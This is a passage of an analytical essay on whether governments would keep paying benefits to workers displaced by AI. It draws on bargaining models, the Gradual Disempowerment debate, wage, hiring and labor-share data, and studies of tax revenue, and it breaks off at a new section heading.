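The groups in the model only partly match those in AI policy. In a democracy, most adults can already vote, so they start with the guarantee that the poor in the model lack. The people who would pay for the benefit, mainly the owners of AI companies, don't control the government. The model becomes relevant if they gain enough influence to block or repeal the benefit, or if officials come to depend on them more than on voters.

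The model also assumes that nobody can take the vote away, but in France it was taken away. The revolution of 1848 led to a vote for all men, then new restrictions in 1850 took it from 2.8 million of them, and a coup followed in 1851. If, in the numerical example, the threat of revolt disappears for good and the elite then have a 10% chance each year of permanently reversing the reform, the vote is worth about 13.2 a year instead of 16. That is less than revolt is worth, so the vote would no longer satisfy the poor.

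One criticism of the original model is that states lacked the means to collect redistributive taxes before they extended the vote, as University of Exeter's *Dictatorship, Democratization, and Trade Policy* notes. This matters less here because modern governments already have large tax systems, so their willingness to pay is more in doubt than their ability.

The poor in the model act together because the rebels can deny a share to anyone who doesn't join them. Real people have to organize, which may be harder for those who no longer share a workplace. The model probably overstates the power of the poor in this respect.

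But the model may understate their chances by assuming that the elite are entirely selfish. It assumes the rich pay nothing unless threatened, whereas real owners and voters often support people who can't threaten them.

The result depends most on the assumption that *q* stays the same. A nineteenth-century elite that faced no threat this year could still expect one eventually, because it would continue to need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. AI could permanently reduce an elite's need for all three.

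### When the threat fades for good

Suppose the poor in the example could revolt this year but never again. The elite's best offer of money would be worth only 10.6 a year on average, because it would amount to a single payment of 6. People who understood this would insist on the vote while they could. A year later, the elite would have no reason to grant the vote or make payments.

A fading threat therefore weakens the promise and makes a better one harder to get. This is a problem for a legislature that plans to pass a simple benefit now and add stronger protection, such as public ownership of AI companies, if the benefit starts to look insecure. The benefit would look insecure because the public was losing its bargaining power, and that loss would also give the companies' owners less reason to accept the protection.

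A threat can also become weaker without becoming rarer. If automated police reduced the value of revolt from 14 to 11, with a 10% chance of a threat each year, temporary payments would be enough to prevent a revolt. If the police reduced the value to 9, less than the poor earn anyway, the elite would not have to pay anything. Owners who can run a factory without its workers have the same advantage in a strike, and in a democracy strikes matter much more often than revolts.

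Economic triggers make late promises harder to enforce. An unemployment trigger fires when employers need fewer workers, so the payment comes due after one source of the public's bargaining power has already weakened. This matters little in an ordinary recession, because everyone expects employers to need the workers again. If demand for human work fell permanently, the public could not count on regaining that power.

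A promise could also replace something better. In the model, the poor reject temporary payments because they know exactly when the payments will stop. Real voters may treat a benefit written into law as settled and stop pressing for anything harder to take away.

None of this follows if people remain necessary. AI might leave plenty of work that only people can do, or that customers want people to do, and governments might still need soldiers and willing taxpayers. Then the threat would keep returning, as in Bismarck's Germany, and a late promise could be quite reliable.

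### The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*

Acemoglu and Robinson's model covers one relationship, between rulers who can be forced to share and people who can force them. Kulveit and colleagues extend the idea to the whole of society. They argue that governments, markets and cultures serve people partly because they can't function without them. AI could remove that need without any system rebelling or seizing power. The argument has six claims:

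1. Large social systems serve human wants fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way by deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and also because the systems rely on human labor and thought.
3. If the systems rely less on people, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
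5. Trouble in one system spreads to others, as when a company uses its wealth to change the law and the new law makes it richer.
6. If the drift goes far enough, people permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and may not even be able to survive.

For a late benefit, the second and third claims matter most. The second is hard to test because, as Kulveit and colleagues admit, nobody has seen a society that didn't rely on people. They cite the historical argument that states extended political rights because they needed taxpayers and soldiers. Treisman's survey offers limited support for the claim about soldiers, since the wish to motivate people to fight probably explains only about 5% of democratizations. A state's need for its people may matter more for other concessions, such as public schools in a country that wants skilled workers.

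The main published critique, *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, disputes the third claim. It argues that even if nobody earns wages, some people will still own capital, and AI can invest it for them. It adds that if AI systems somehow earned their own income, people could tax it at more than 50% and share out the proceeds.

Such a tax would work if the government wanted to collect it and share the money. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this kind of solution moves the burden onto the state. Citizens, whose taxes the state depends on today, would come to depend on its payments. Capital income has a similar weakness for people with small savings. A worker who loses their savings can start again from wages, but a person who can't earn has no other source of income if the state stops protecting their savings.

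The fifth claim could also work in reverse. Voters who still control the government can regulate companies, which reduces the companies' power to corrupt the government. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that connections between systems can help or harm, so the claim shows only that a loss of influence could spread. Whether it does depends on which system weakens first and how quickly the others respond.

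The sixth claim is the weakest. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* asks how the few people who run leading governments and AI companies would lose control if their AI systems gave them honest advice. It expects power to concentrate among capital owners, executives and officials, and guesses that this is about ten times more likely than well-behaved AI leaving everyone powerless. This is a serious objection to the idea that all of humanity would lose control. But a laid-off household waiting for its benefit is in much the same position whether a few hundred people hold all the power or nobody does. Premise 3 therefore requires far less than the sixth claim. It requires only that states lose an incentive to put citizens' interests first once citizens' labor has no economic value, and the critique accepts this.

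The critique also argues for waiting, because a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and they will have better AI to help them respond. This argument is persuasive for problems that leave people able to respond, such as badly designed training programs. It is much less persuasive for a loss of bargaining power, because people need that power to make anyone act on what they have learned.

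### If sharing becomes cheap

People may not need bargaining power if AI makes a country so rich that supporting everyone takes only a small share of its income. Suppose average income is 60,000 and a decent minimum costs 20,000 a person. Giving everyone the minimum takes a third of national income. If income grows tenfold and the minimum still costs 20,000, providing it takes about 3%. Owners who would fight a tax of a third might accept one of 3% out of kindness, or to avoid living among desperate people.

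History gives this objection some support. Acemoglu and Robinson think British women won the vote mostly because values changed. There was little threat of revolt, but giving women the vote also moved little money from rich to poor. Sympathy seems more likely to win a concession when the people granting it have little to lose.

But even a cheap benefit lasts only if someone decides to pay it every year. The poorest half of the world's population earns less than a tenth of total income, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2024). Doubling the poorer half's income would cost the richer half at most about a ninth of its own, but the richer half gives nothing close to that. People may feel more responsible for their fellow citizens than for foreigners, in which case this comparison exaggerates the danger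 within one country. It still shows that people who could afford to share often don't when the recipients can't make them.

People who hold power also care about their position relative to others. Even a payment that costs a ruler almost nothing can fund an opposition newspaper or a rival's campaign. The ruler may therefore prefer benefits that officials can withdraw from troublemakers, which would keep people fed but make them less free to object. A government in an arms race may also come to see even 3% of national income as money it could spend on more computers and weapons.

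Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* disempowerment, in which people stay well off but lose influence, from *absolute* disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. The abundance objection mostly addresses the absolute kind, and it assumes that necessities stay cheap. They may become expensive, because AI systems also need land and energy, and their owners could outbid households for both. The 20,000 minimum might then not cover food and rent, even in a very rich country. Somebody would have to raise it, and the recipients might have no way to force an increase.

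## Whether workers lose leverage before unemployment rises

The public's ability to obtain payment may shrink before economic triggers fire (premise 4). For workers, this would mean that employers need them less while the unemployment rate still looks normal. A simple wage negotiation shows how this could happen.

### A wage cut without a layoff

Suppose a worker produces 100 a month for a firm and would have 40 a month to live on without the job. Any wage between 40 and 100 leaves both better off than no deal, so they have a surplus of 60 to divide. If they split it evenly, the wage is 70 and the firm keeps 30.

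Then an AI system that can do the whole job becomes available for 60 a month. The firm could now make 40 without the worker, so the surplus from keeping her shrinks to 20, the AI's price minus the 40 she could live on. An even split of that surplus gives her a wage of 50. The firm doesn't buy the AI, and nobody loses a job. It would replace her only if the AI cost less than 40, because above that price they can still agree on a wage that suits them both.

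The table shows what happens if the AI costs 100 at first and gets a fifth cheaper every year.

| Year | Cost of the AI | Wage | What the firm would lose if she quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| 1 | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| 2 | 64 | 52 | 12 |
| 3 | 51 | 46 | 6 |
| 4 | 41 | 40.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 33 | Replaced | Nothing |

The last column measures her bargaining power. It has almost disappeared by year four, but unemployment doesn't rise until year five.

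The even split assumes that the firm can threaten to replace the worker with AI even when doing so would reduce its earnings. If the firm can use only threats that it would gain from carrying out, the wage stays at 70 until the AI costs less than 70, and then falls with the AI's price. The worker keeps her pay for longer, but she still earns only 41 in the year before the firm replaces her.

AI can also strengthen her bargaining position. If it raises her output to 150 but can't do the job without her, an even split gives her 95, and the firm would lose 55 if she quit.

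Leduc and Liu (2024), in *Automation, Bargaining Power*, model a whole economy in which the threat of replacement weakens workers in wage negotiations and keeps wages from rising much in good times. An earlier version, *Robots or Workers?*, used the model to explain why American wages grew slowly after the 2007–09 recession even when unemployment had fallen very low. In the model, the option to automate also makes firms more willing to create jobs, because a vacancy is worth more if a machine could fill it. So workers could lose bargaining power while the job market appeared to be improving. The model fits the wage and employment data, but that doesn't rule out other reasons for slow wage growth.

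### Losses that the unemployment rate misses

A firm can shrink its workforce without dismissing anyone. If a tenth of its staff leave each year and it hires no replacements, 100 employees become 73 after three years. The people it would have hired may stay in school, stop looking for work or take a worse job elsewhere, and none of them would raise the unemployment rate.

A weaker strike threat can be just as hard to see, because union leaders who expect AI to keep an office running during a strike may accept a smaller raise instead of calling one.

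Leverage can fall before AI can do the work, because people invest less in skills they expect it to learn. Suppose a course costs 30,000 and raises a graduate's pay by 4,000 a year, or 120,000 over a 30-year career. A student who expects AI to take over the job after six years would get back only 24,000, so she doesn't enroll. Similarly, if a trainee costs a firm 20,000 in the first year and earns it 5,000 in each later year, the firm profits only if she stays useful for more than four years after that first year. A firm that expects AI to do the trainee's job in three years won't hire her.

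If those expectations prove wrong, the remaining skilled workers become scarce and can ask for more. But a shortage of skilled workers also gives firms another reason to automate, so the prediction may be partly self-fulfilling. Either way, the student who skipped the course has less bargaining power, even if she is working full-time in another job.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best evidence of a hidden loss is about hiring. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month at the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups, ranked by how suited their tasks are to language models.

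From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than it would be if it had grown as fast as in the other groups. That gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%.

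Employers created this gap by hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The share of young workers leaving their jobs fell, and it fell at least as much in exposed occupations as in others. Young workers' employment declined most where people mainly use AI to automate tasks, and was flat or rising where they mainly use it to help them work.

A loss of this size would barely affect an unemployment trigger. The two most exposed groups employed 57% of workers aged 22 to 25 in 2022, so the shortfall equals about 12% of that age group, which makes up less than a tenth of the sample. Even if every missing job had left someone unemployed and the sample matched the country, the national rate would have risen by little more than one percentage point in three and a half years. Spread evenly, that rise would never set off the Sahm Rule.

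It is much less certain that AI caused the gap. Young workers' employment fell 18 points further in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. Controlling for exposure to interest rates made almost no difference, but controlling for the share of college graduates in each occupation halved the gap to 9 points and made it hard to distinguish from zero. Education may be a rival explanation, or it may be part of how AI affects jobs, since language models are good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. The two sets of occupations had also diverged before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and national surveys show a smaller gap than the ADP records do. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive, not causal.

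Anthropic's March 2026 labor-market study used the government's household survey to compare the quarter of workers whose jobs had the most automated use of AI with the 30% whose jobs had almost none. Since late 2022, unemployment had not risen measurably faster in the more exposed group, although the method could detect only differences of about one percentage point or more. People aged 22 to 25 started new jobs in exposed occupations at a rate that averaged 14% below its 2022 level, a barely statistically significant result.

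The same study found no rise in unemployment among young workers in exposed occupations. One possible reason is that the survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never worked is not counted under any occupation. Other young people may have stayed in their old jobs, found different ones or gone back to school.

A large hidden group of jobless graduates looks unlikely, though. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined June to August 2026, because graduates' unemployment is highest in summer and AI use at work was by then widespread. They found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. The result held when they included people who wanted a job but didn't count as unemployed, which raised the graduates'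 rate by almost two percentage points. Their measure would still miss graduates who settled for a different kind of work, such as an aspiring programmer working in a café.

A weak job market could also explain some of the decline. Lichtenberg's *The AI boom hits its 'final stages' as Anthropic goes public* (2026) reports that American employers were adding only about 50,000 jobs a month in November 2026. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, argues that when employers hire and fire few people, new entrants suffer most because they have no job to keep (essay summarized in 凤凰网, *Anthropic：AI没有导致失业率的增加*, 2026). McCrory accepts that young people are finding it harder to get jobs exposed to AI, but thinks the evidence is too weak to blame AI for all of it.

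### What has happened to pay

In the wage example, the worker loses pay and keeps her job. Researchers disagree about whether this is happening.

In *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining*, Arnoud (2019) combined American survey data with an index of how easily machines could do each job. Workers earned less where the threat of automation was greater, even if employers had not adopted the machines. The effect was larger where unions were stronger, perhaps because union members had more to lose, having won a larger share of the surplus. Experience also added less to pay in threatened occupations, which gives people less reason to build a career in them. The study predates ChatGPT, and jobs that are easy to automate may pay less for other reasons.

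In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a more recent study from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) followed 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They used records of conversations with Claude to identify the ones most exposed to AI. In those occupations, they found a 6.7% decline in real wage growth after 2023 and no detectable effect on employment. The decline was 24.3% for service workers, with no significant effect for top earners. They estimate that 5.8 million workers are losing at least $28 billion a year in total, or about $4,800 each.

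Brynjolfsson and colleagues found almost the reverse, with fewer jobs for young people in exposed occupations and no matching change in base pay. The two studies measure different things. Average pay in an occupation can fall because the mix of workers has changed, even if no individual's pay has fallen. Base pay leaves out bonuses and may be slow to reflect a loss of leverage, since employers rarely cut the salaries of existing staff. If workers were losing leverage, the first signs might be worse offers to new recruits and smaller raises for everyone else.

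The Apollo result matches the wage example most closely, but relying on it would be a mistake while the larger payroll study's results conflict with it.

### The falling labor share

A wage squeeze that doesn't show up in the unemployment rate should still show up in the labor share. In the wage example, the labor share falls from 70% to 50% of what the worker produces when the AI's price drops to 60.

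The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated the US labor share for early 2026 at 54.1%, the lowest since its series began in 1947, as Indeed Hiring Lab reported. It later revised the figure to 53.7%, according to Quartz (2026). By the second quarter the share was 52.8%, compared with 63.9% in early 2000, Popular Information reports.

Most of this decline happened before employers could use language models. The share has fallen by an average of about 0.4 percentage points a year since 2000, but recently it has been falling about twice as fast. FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), a government data series, shows the third quarter 1.6% below its level a year earlier, a drop of nearly one percentage point. We would expect this acceleration if AI were weakening workers, but one or two years of a series with large revisions are weak evidence. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consulting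 firm EY-Parthenon, thinks the productivity gains behind the decline mostly predate AI. He attributes them to a decade of automation, slower hiring after the pandemic and capital spending, according to Shopifreaks' *Workers' share of US income falls to a record low of 52.8%* (2026).

A falling labor share doesn't have to mean falling wages. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, start from an identity:

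*wage = labor share × output per hour*

If automation cuts the labor share by 1% but raises output per hour by 3.4%, wages rise by about 2.4%. This is roughly their estimate for the United States. They attribute 16% of the country's real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling labor share, and estimate that further automation would also raise average wages in eleven other rich countries.

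Their result assumes competitive markets, in which employers can't hold pay below what workers add to output. Autor and Kausik would expect wages to fall too if the labor share is falling because companies have gained market power. The wage example is closer to the market power case, since the firm gains by pushing down the pay of a worker who produces as much as before.

Workers may lose influence even if wages rise. Autor and Kausik warn that a lower labor share widens inequality, because a small part of the population owns most capital, and that this could destabilize democratic governments. But the worker whose output AI raises to 150 has more leverage than before, even though she earns only 63% of what she produces, down from 70%. The labor share alone doesn't show whether a worker is in her position or could be replaced by AI.

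### Unions and strikes

Unions combine the small leverage of each worker into a threat that employers have to take seriously. Hertel-Fernandez (2026) notes in *Solidarity Insurance for AI* that union membership in the United States has fallen from roughly a third of the workforce in the 1950s to about one in ten. That decline was mostly over before AI arrived, so AI can't have caused it, but American workers now have less organized power to protect them from AI.

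Industrial robots may show how automation affects unions. In *Robots Replacing Trade Unions*, Agnolin, Anelli and colleagues (2025) studied regions of 15 western European countries from 2002 to 2018. Union density, the share of workers who belong to a union, fell in regions more exposed to robots because jobs moved from industries with strong unions to industries with weak ones. They found no clear evidence of a decline within the exposed industries themselves. In a plain-language summary, they conclude that workers haven't lost interest in acting together but increasingly have jobs that are hard to unionize.

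This finding may not carry over to AI, because the jobs most exposed to language models are office jobs, many of which were never unionized. An essay in The New Republic argues that these workers may disappear from their professions before they see themselves as a group. It also compares a profession that stops hiring beginners to a population with too few births. The comparison fits a hiring freeze well, but the essay offers little evidence that such a profession loses the ability to organize.

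Direct evidence on strikes is thin, partly because the most effective threats never become strikes. A year with few strikes could mean that employers gave in early or that unions had given up. Researchers would learn more from settlement terms, for example by checking whether unions are accepting smaller raises where AI could cover for striking workers.

Hertel-Fernandez proposes "Solidarity Insurance", a benefit that would also increase workers' leverage. Workers could choose to get their unemployment insurance from a fund run by a union or another worker organization, and their payroll contributions would go to that fund. Unions would gain contact with workers in industries where they have few members. The plan would have to start early to do much good, because it is meant to build the organizations workers would need when displacement came.

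### Where workers may be getting stronger

When AI does most of a job, the part it can't do may become more valuable. McCrory notes that Claude does not perform every task of any occupation in the US government's classification. People still have to deal with colleagues, meet customers and handle physical objects. If a worker who can do the remaining part leaves, the rest of the work is delayed.

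Anthropic's staff are an early example. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. The company wrote more code per person and closed more sales per salesperson. Human attention was the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

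Those gains went mainly to people who already had experience. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) quotes figures from the study showing that juniors fell from 27% to 9% of the company's technical hires, although total technical hiring grew. Hiring managers now care more about judgment and less about technical expertise. Anthropic makes the AI and uses it unusually heavily, so most employers are probably well behind it, if they are following the same path at all.

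Bottleneck workers' leverage helps other workers only if they choose to use it that way. A senior engineer who can't be replaced may win a large raise for herself while the firm stops hiring beginners. The leverage may also be temporary, because the bottleneck task is the one the firm would gain most by automating.

The Trades Union Congress (TUC), Britain's federation of unions, argues in *Workers actually have significant leverage on AI right now* (2026) that workers currently have leverage because companies are struggling to use AI well. Only one in six British firms is adopting it, and managers need workers' knowledge of how the work is done. Ford had to rehire veteran engineers after its AI systems failed. Governments also want to avoid a backlash from voters. The TUC calls this a "window" and wants unions to use it to secure a say over AI and a share of the gains. Its argument gives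 reason to doubt that workers have already lost much leverage, but it also supports premise 4. If workers have leverage because employers haven't yet learned to use AI, they may lose some of it as employers learn, which could happen well before unemployment rises.

### Is technology to blame?

In the Economic Policy Institute paper *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, Bivens and Zipperer (2024) blame political decisions, rather than technology, for weakening workers. Those decisions let unions decline, let the federal minimum wage lose value and tolerated high unemployment. Employers with too much power can use new technology to take more of what a firm earns, but in a more balanced labor market the same technology could raise pay.

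The late 1990s are the best evidence for the view that workers keep their leverage until unemployment rises. The internet spread quickly and productivity growth jumped, yet most workers got healthy raises because unemployment was so low that employers had to compete for them. If fast technological change were enough to weaken workers, they should have done badly in those years.

The 2010s are harder for this view to explain. Unemployment was very low by the end of the decade, yet Leduc and Liu argue that the threat of automation still held wages back. Bivens and Zipperer would point out that unemployment had first stayed high for years, and that unions were far weaker than they once were. The two explanations are compatible, since a threat to automate is more effective against workers who have no union and few other offers. But AI that can do a worker's whole job would compete with workers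 in a way that the internet of the 1990s mostly couldn't, and Bivens and Zipperer acknowledge that AI could be the exception.

Their history also gives premise 4 some support that doesn't depend on AI. In June 2026 American unemployment was 4.2%, close to full employment, while union membership and the labor share were at or near historic lows. Workers had lost much of their power over several decades as unemployment repeatedly rose and fell, so low unemployment is poor evidence that they still have it.

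### Earlier signals than unemployment

The unemployment rate would be enough to detect a sudden wave of layoffs. Anthropic calculates that if employers dismissed everyone in the most exposed tenth of the workforce, national unemployment would rise from 4% to 13%, enough to meet nearly every threshold proposed in 2026. A slow loss of leverage is harder to detect, and other figures might show it sooner than the unemployment rate.

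| Indicator | Sign of lost leverage | Why it could mislead | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring of young people in exposed jobs | Falls behind hiring in other jobs | A slow economy also hurts beginners first | A clear gap, but its cause is uncertain |
| Pay in exposed jobs | Grows more slowly than output | The mix of workers changes | Edlich and Slok find a loss; Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't |
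| Extra pay for experience | Shrinks in jobs AI can do | It takes years to measure | Arnoud found it lower in threatened jobs before ChatGPT |
| Labor share | Falls faster than its earlier trend | It can fall while wages rise | A record low, but most of the fall predates AI |
| Union settlements | Smaller raises and more concessions | Prices and profits also affect them | Little direct evidence |

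These readings make it plausible that workers lose leverage before unemployment rises, but they do not establish it. The evidence is strongest for people trying to enter a few occupations. It is weak for the workforce as a whole, because total employment has kept growing and employers still spend about half of national income on labor. A general strike would still halt the economy. Workers have not yet lost the kind of leverage that could make a legislature pay a benefit, but the hiring figures suggest it might begin to weaken among people trying to enter those occupations.

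Among these indicators, the labor share is the easiest to write into law, but legislators would have to choose the measure carefully. Revisions matter too, because a trigger at 54% would have fired for early 2026 only on the revised figure. The Commerce Department publishes a different measure, pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income. It stood at 49.6% in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). A trigger at 50% would have fired on that measure while the Bureau's was still almost three points above it in the latest quarter.

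The hiring gap is closer to what premise 4 describes, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* already tracks employment by age and exposure to AI. But the dashboard covers only firms that use one payroll company, and researchers choose which occupations count as exposed. Legislators would need official data before they could tie large payments to the hiring gap. Until then, a widening gap could trigger a cheap measure, such as subsidies for employers that train beginners. The subsidies would also come early enough to help, since a profession is much harder to rebuild after a decade in which hardly anyone has entered it.

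## Whether governments stop depending on workers' taxes

Governments need workers too, because most of their revenue comes from taxing work. In the United States, about three-quarters of federal tax revenue comes from labor, according to *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026). *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, a RAND report (Price and Suresh, 2026), gives a higher figure, 84%, because it counts all individual income taxes, including those on investments.

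If AI moves income from workers to the owners of capital, a government might be unable to afford to support people who lose their jobs. It might also no longer need the taxes on those people's work. Only the second change weakens the public's bargaining power, and it can happen while government revenue is rising.

### How revenue can grow while dependence shrinks

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government taxes labor income at 30% and capital income at 15%, and that AI cuts labor's share of income from 60% to 40%. The table shows tax revenue as a percentage of GDP before the change.

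| | Before AI | After AI, no growth | After AI, GDP 20% larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax from labor | 18 | 12 | 14.4 |
| Tax from capital | 6 | 9 | 10.8 |
| Total revenue | 24 | 21 | 25.2 |
| Labor's part of revenue | 75% | 57% | 57% |

Without growth, the government loses an eighth of its revenue. If the economy grows by more than about 14%, the government collects more than before. With 20% growth, it can afford more but depends less on workers.

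These percentages understate how much governments need workers today. If everyone stopped working tomorrow, most companies would make no profit, so the tax on capital would disappear along with the tax on wages. The 57% would be accurate only if companies could keep earning profits without workers. A fall in labor's share of tax revenue therefore reduces the public's bargaining power much more if machines can run the economy alone.

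### Whether the money will be there

Several American forecasts suggest that revenue would hold up. According to *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026), by the technology think tank ITIF, the labor share would have to fall from 57% to about 52% in a single year before revenue fell. For revenue to stay below its starting level for ten years, the share would have to keep falling, to about 21%.

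ITIF's model lowers its revenue estimate by counting no tax on the income that moves to capital, but raises it by assuming that GDP grows by more than 4% a year. That growth rate seems to include inflation, so revenue that only held steady would buy less each year. ITIF concludes that Congress shouldn't shift taxes toward capital. But if revenue held steady while the labor share fell to 21%, the government would get far less of it from workers, so the calculation also shows how dependence on workers' taxes could shrink without a budget crisis.

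In other estimates, faster growth brings smaller fiscal gains than one might expect. A Yale Budget Lab study, summarized in TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026), estimates that rapid AI growth could add $216 billion, or 3.3%, to federal revenue by 2030. The gain would be about twice as large if labor kept its share of income. The expected deficit that year is $2.2 trillion (Axios, *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem*, 2026). *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* (Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash, 2026) estimates that a very large rise in productivity could cut deficits by about 5% of GDP by 2036. Costs such as longer retirements and support for displaced workers could offset more than half of that.

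Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) look thirty years ahead in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* In their most extreme scenario, AI makes GDP 35% larger and all the extra income goes to capital owners in the richest fifth of the population. The government taxes that extra income at about 15%, compared with an average of 25.9% on all of that group's income. Federal debt still ends up 49% of GDP lower than it would have been without the extra growth.

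This improvement comes partly from not sharing the gains widely. In a milder scenario in which everyone's income rises in proportion, debt falls by 39% of GDP, and 30 of those 39 points come from spending growing more slowly than the economy. For example, Social Security payments to current retirees rise with prices, not national income. Dynan and colleagues calculate that sharing the gains by giving every American $15,000 a year would cost over $5 trillion, nearly as much as the government now spends on everything except defense and interest.

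Price and Suresh are more pessimistic because they model AI that replaces workers outright. If a few companies control the AI and charge monopoly prices, most of the lost wages become profits, but corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to match the rates on labor. If competition makes AI very cheap, many of those profits disappear too. Consumers then gain through lower prices, but no government taxes that gain as income.

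The outlook is also worse for countries that buy their AI from abroad, since they often can't tax the profits. *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base* (Ieong, Saputra and colleagues) simulates an average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Over ten years, total revenue is roughly flat at best and 15% lower at worst. Including the cost of modest support for displaced workers, the loss reaches 28%. The United States, which has many of the leading AI companies, can probably keep paying for benefits if AI raises growth, but many other countries may not be able to.

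### From taxing work to taxing spending

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, ask which taxes would still work if machines could do almost all valuable work. They divide this change into two stages. In the first, a *post-labor economy*, human work earns little, but people still consume most of what the machines produce. In the second, an *AGI economy*, AI systems also use a growing share of what they produce, for example to build more data centers and power plants, which leaves a smaller share for people.

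The tax on wages is the first to fail. A higher rate collects more from each hour of work, but people then work fewer hours. In the model, the most that a government can collect from labor, as a share of the economy's output, is:

*maximum labor-tax revenue = s ÷ (1 + ε × s)*

Here *s* is the labor share, and *ε* measures how strongly working hours respond to take-home pay. The table uses *ε* = 0.5, so a 1% cut in take-home pay reduces hours by about 0.5%.

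| Labor share | Tax rate that raises the most | Maximum revenue, as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77% | 46% |
| 40% | 83% | 33% |
| 20% | 91% | 18% |
| 5% | 98% | 5% |

All American taxes total about 25% of GDP. By this formula, labor taxes alone could raise that much until the labor share fell to about 29%, when the tax rate would have to be almost 90%. The limit is a share of output, so labor taxes could still raise more money if AI made the economy much larger.

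Korinek and Lockwood would make consumption taxes, such as sales taxes, the main source of revenue in a post-labor economy. Workers pay these taxes when they spend their wages, as do owners when they spend their profits. If the tax rate stays constant, it also doesn't change the return on saving. Suppose an owner has $100, can earn 5% by waiting a year, and a fifth of whatever she spends goes to tax. She can buy goods worth $80 today or $84 next year, so waiting still earns her 5%. A 20% tax on her capital income would cut that to 4% and discourage investment.

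One objection to relying on consumption taxes is that consumption falls when wages do, since most households, as Price and Suresh note, rely on labor income to pay for what they buy. If $100 of income moves from workers who spend $95 of it to owners who spend $40, a 20% tax on spending raises $8 instead of $19. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, the owners only postpone the tax, because their savings grow and they pay when they spend them. But a government has to pay benefits this year, and it may never collect the tax if the owners keep reinvesting.

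Consumption taxes also tend to take a larger share of a poor household's income than of a rich one's, because poor households save little. Korinek and Lockwood reply that a government can tax each person's income minus savings, at rates that rise with that amount, and pay out the revenue as benefits.

In an AGI economy there may be too little human consumption to tax, so the government would have to tax the AI systems' capital. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting a growing tree, since taking more now leaves less to grow. In their simplest model, the best tax is about 4% of the capital a year, which equals a common estimate of the rate at which people discount the future. If AI is very productive and the model makes different assumptions about people's preferences, the best tax is about 11%.

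| When | What Korinek and Lockwood advise |
|---|---|
| Now | Extend consumption taxes and make them harder to evade; learn to identify profits above what investors need; build up public or widely held stakes in AI companies |
| Post-labor economy | Rely mainly on consumption taxes, including taxes on AI services sold to consumers but not to businesses |
| AGI economy | Tax AI capital directly, including computing power and robots |

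Korinek and Lockwood oppose taxing computing power now, which they compare to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. Leaving the most important tax until last is good for growth but risky for the public. By then, owners will have the most to lose from the tax and workers may have little bargaining power left, so a promise to pass it later has the same commitment problem as a promise of later benefits. The stakes that Korinek and Lockwood recommend acquiring now would reduce this risk, because the public would already own some of the capital.

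### Full automation and the taxes that survive it

In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) compare taxes by working out who would earn the income in a fully automated economy. In their model, production needs both physical equipment, such as robots and computers, and instructions for using it, which come from people or AI software. As long as some essential tasks require people, human work stays scarce and keeps a substantial share of income.

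Once AI can do every essential task, companies can copy the software onto any available computer. Equipment is then the scarce part, and its owners receive nearly all the income. Similarly, if perfect truck drivers were free, truck owners would receive most of the income from trucking.

A tax on wages would then raise almost nothing. A token tax, such as the one in H.R. 10044, might reduce inequality at first, but this effect would fade as software's share of income shrank. A consumption tax would keep working, though it would reduce inequality less than a tax on concentrated capital income.

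That leaves two strong options. A government can tax capital and pay the revenue to everyone, or it can give everyone a share of the capital, which Growiec and colleagues call "universal basic capital". They suspect shared ownership would be more durable. If a few people still owned the capital, they could hide their income, move it abroad or lobby for the payments to grow more slowly than their profits. A share of capital would automatically grow with the economy, but people must not be able to sell it, or ownership would become concentrated again.

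These results describe the economy's eventual state, which could take a long time to reach. The economic model leaves out AI companies' market power. A company with the only first-rate AI model could charge high prices for years, and a token tax could raise a lot of revenue during that time.

### Capital that can leave

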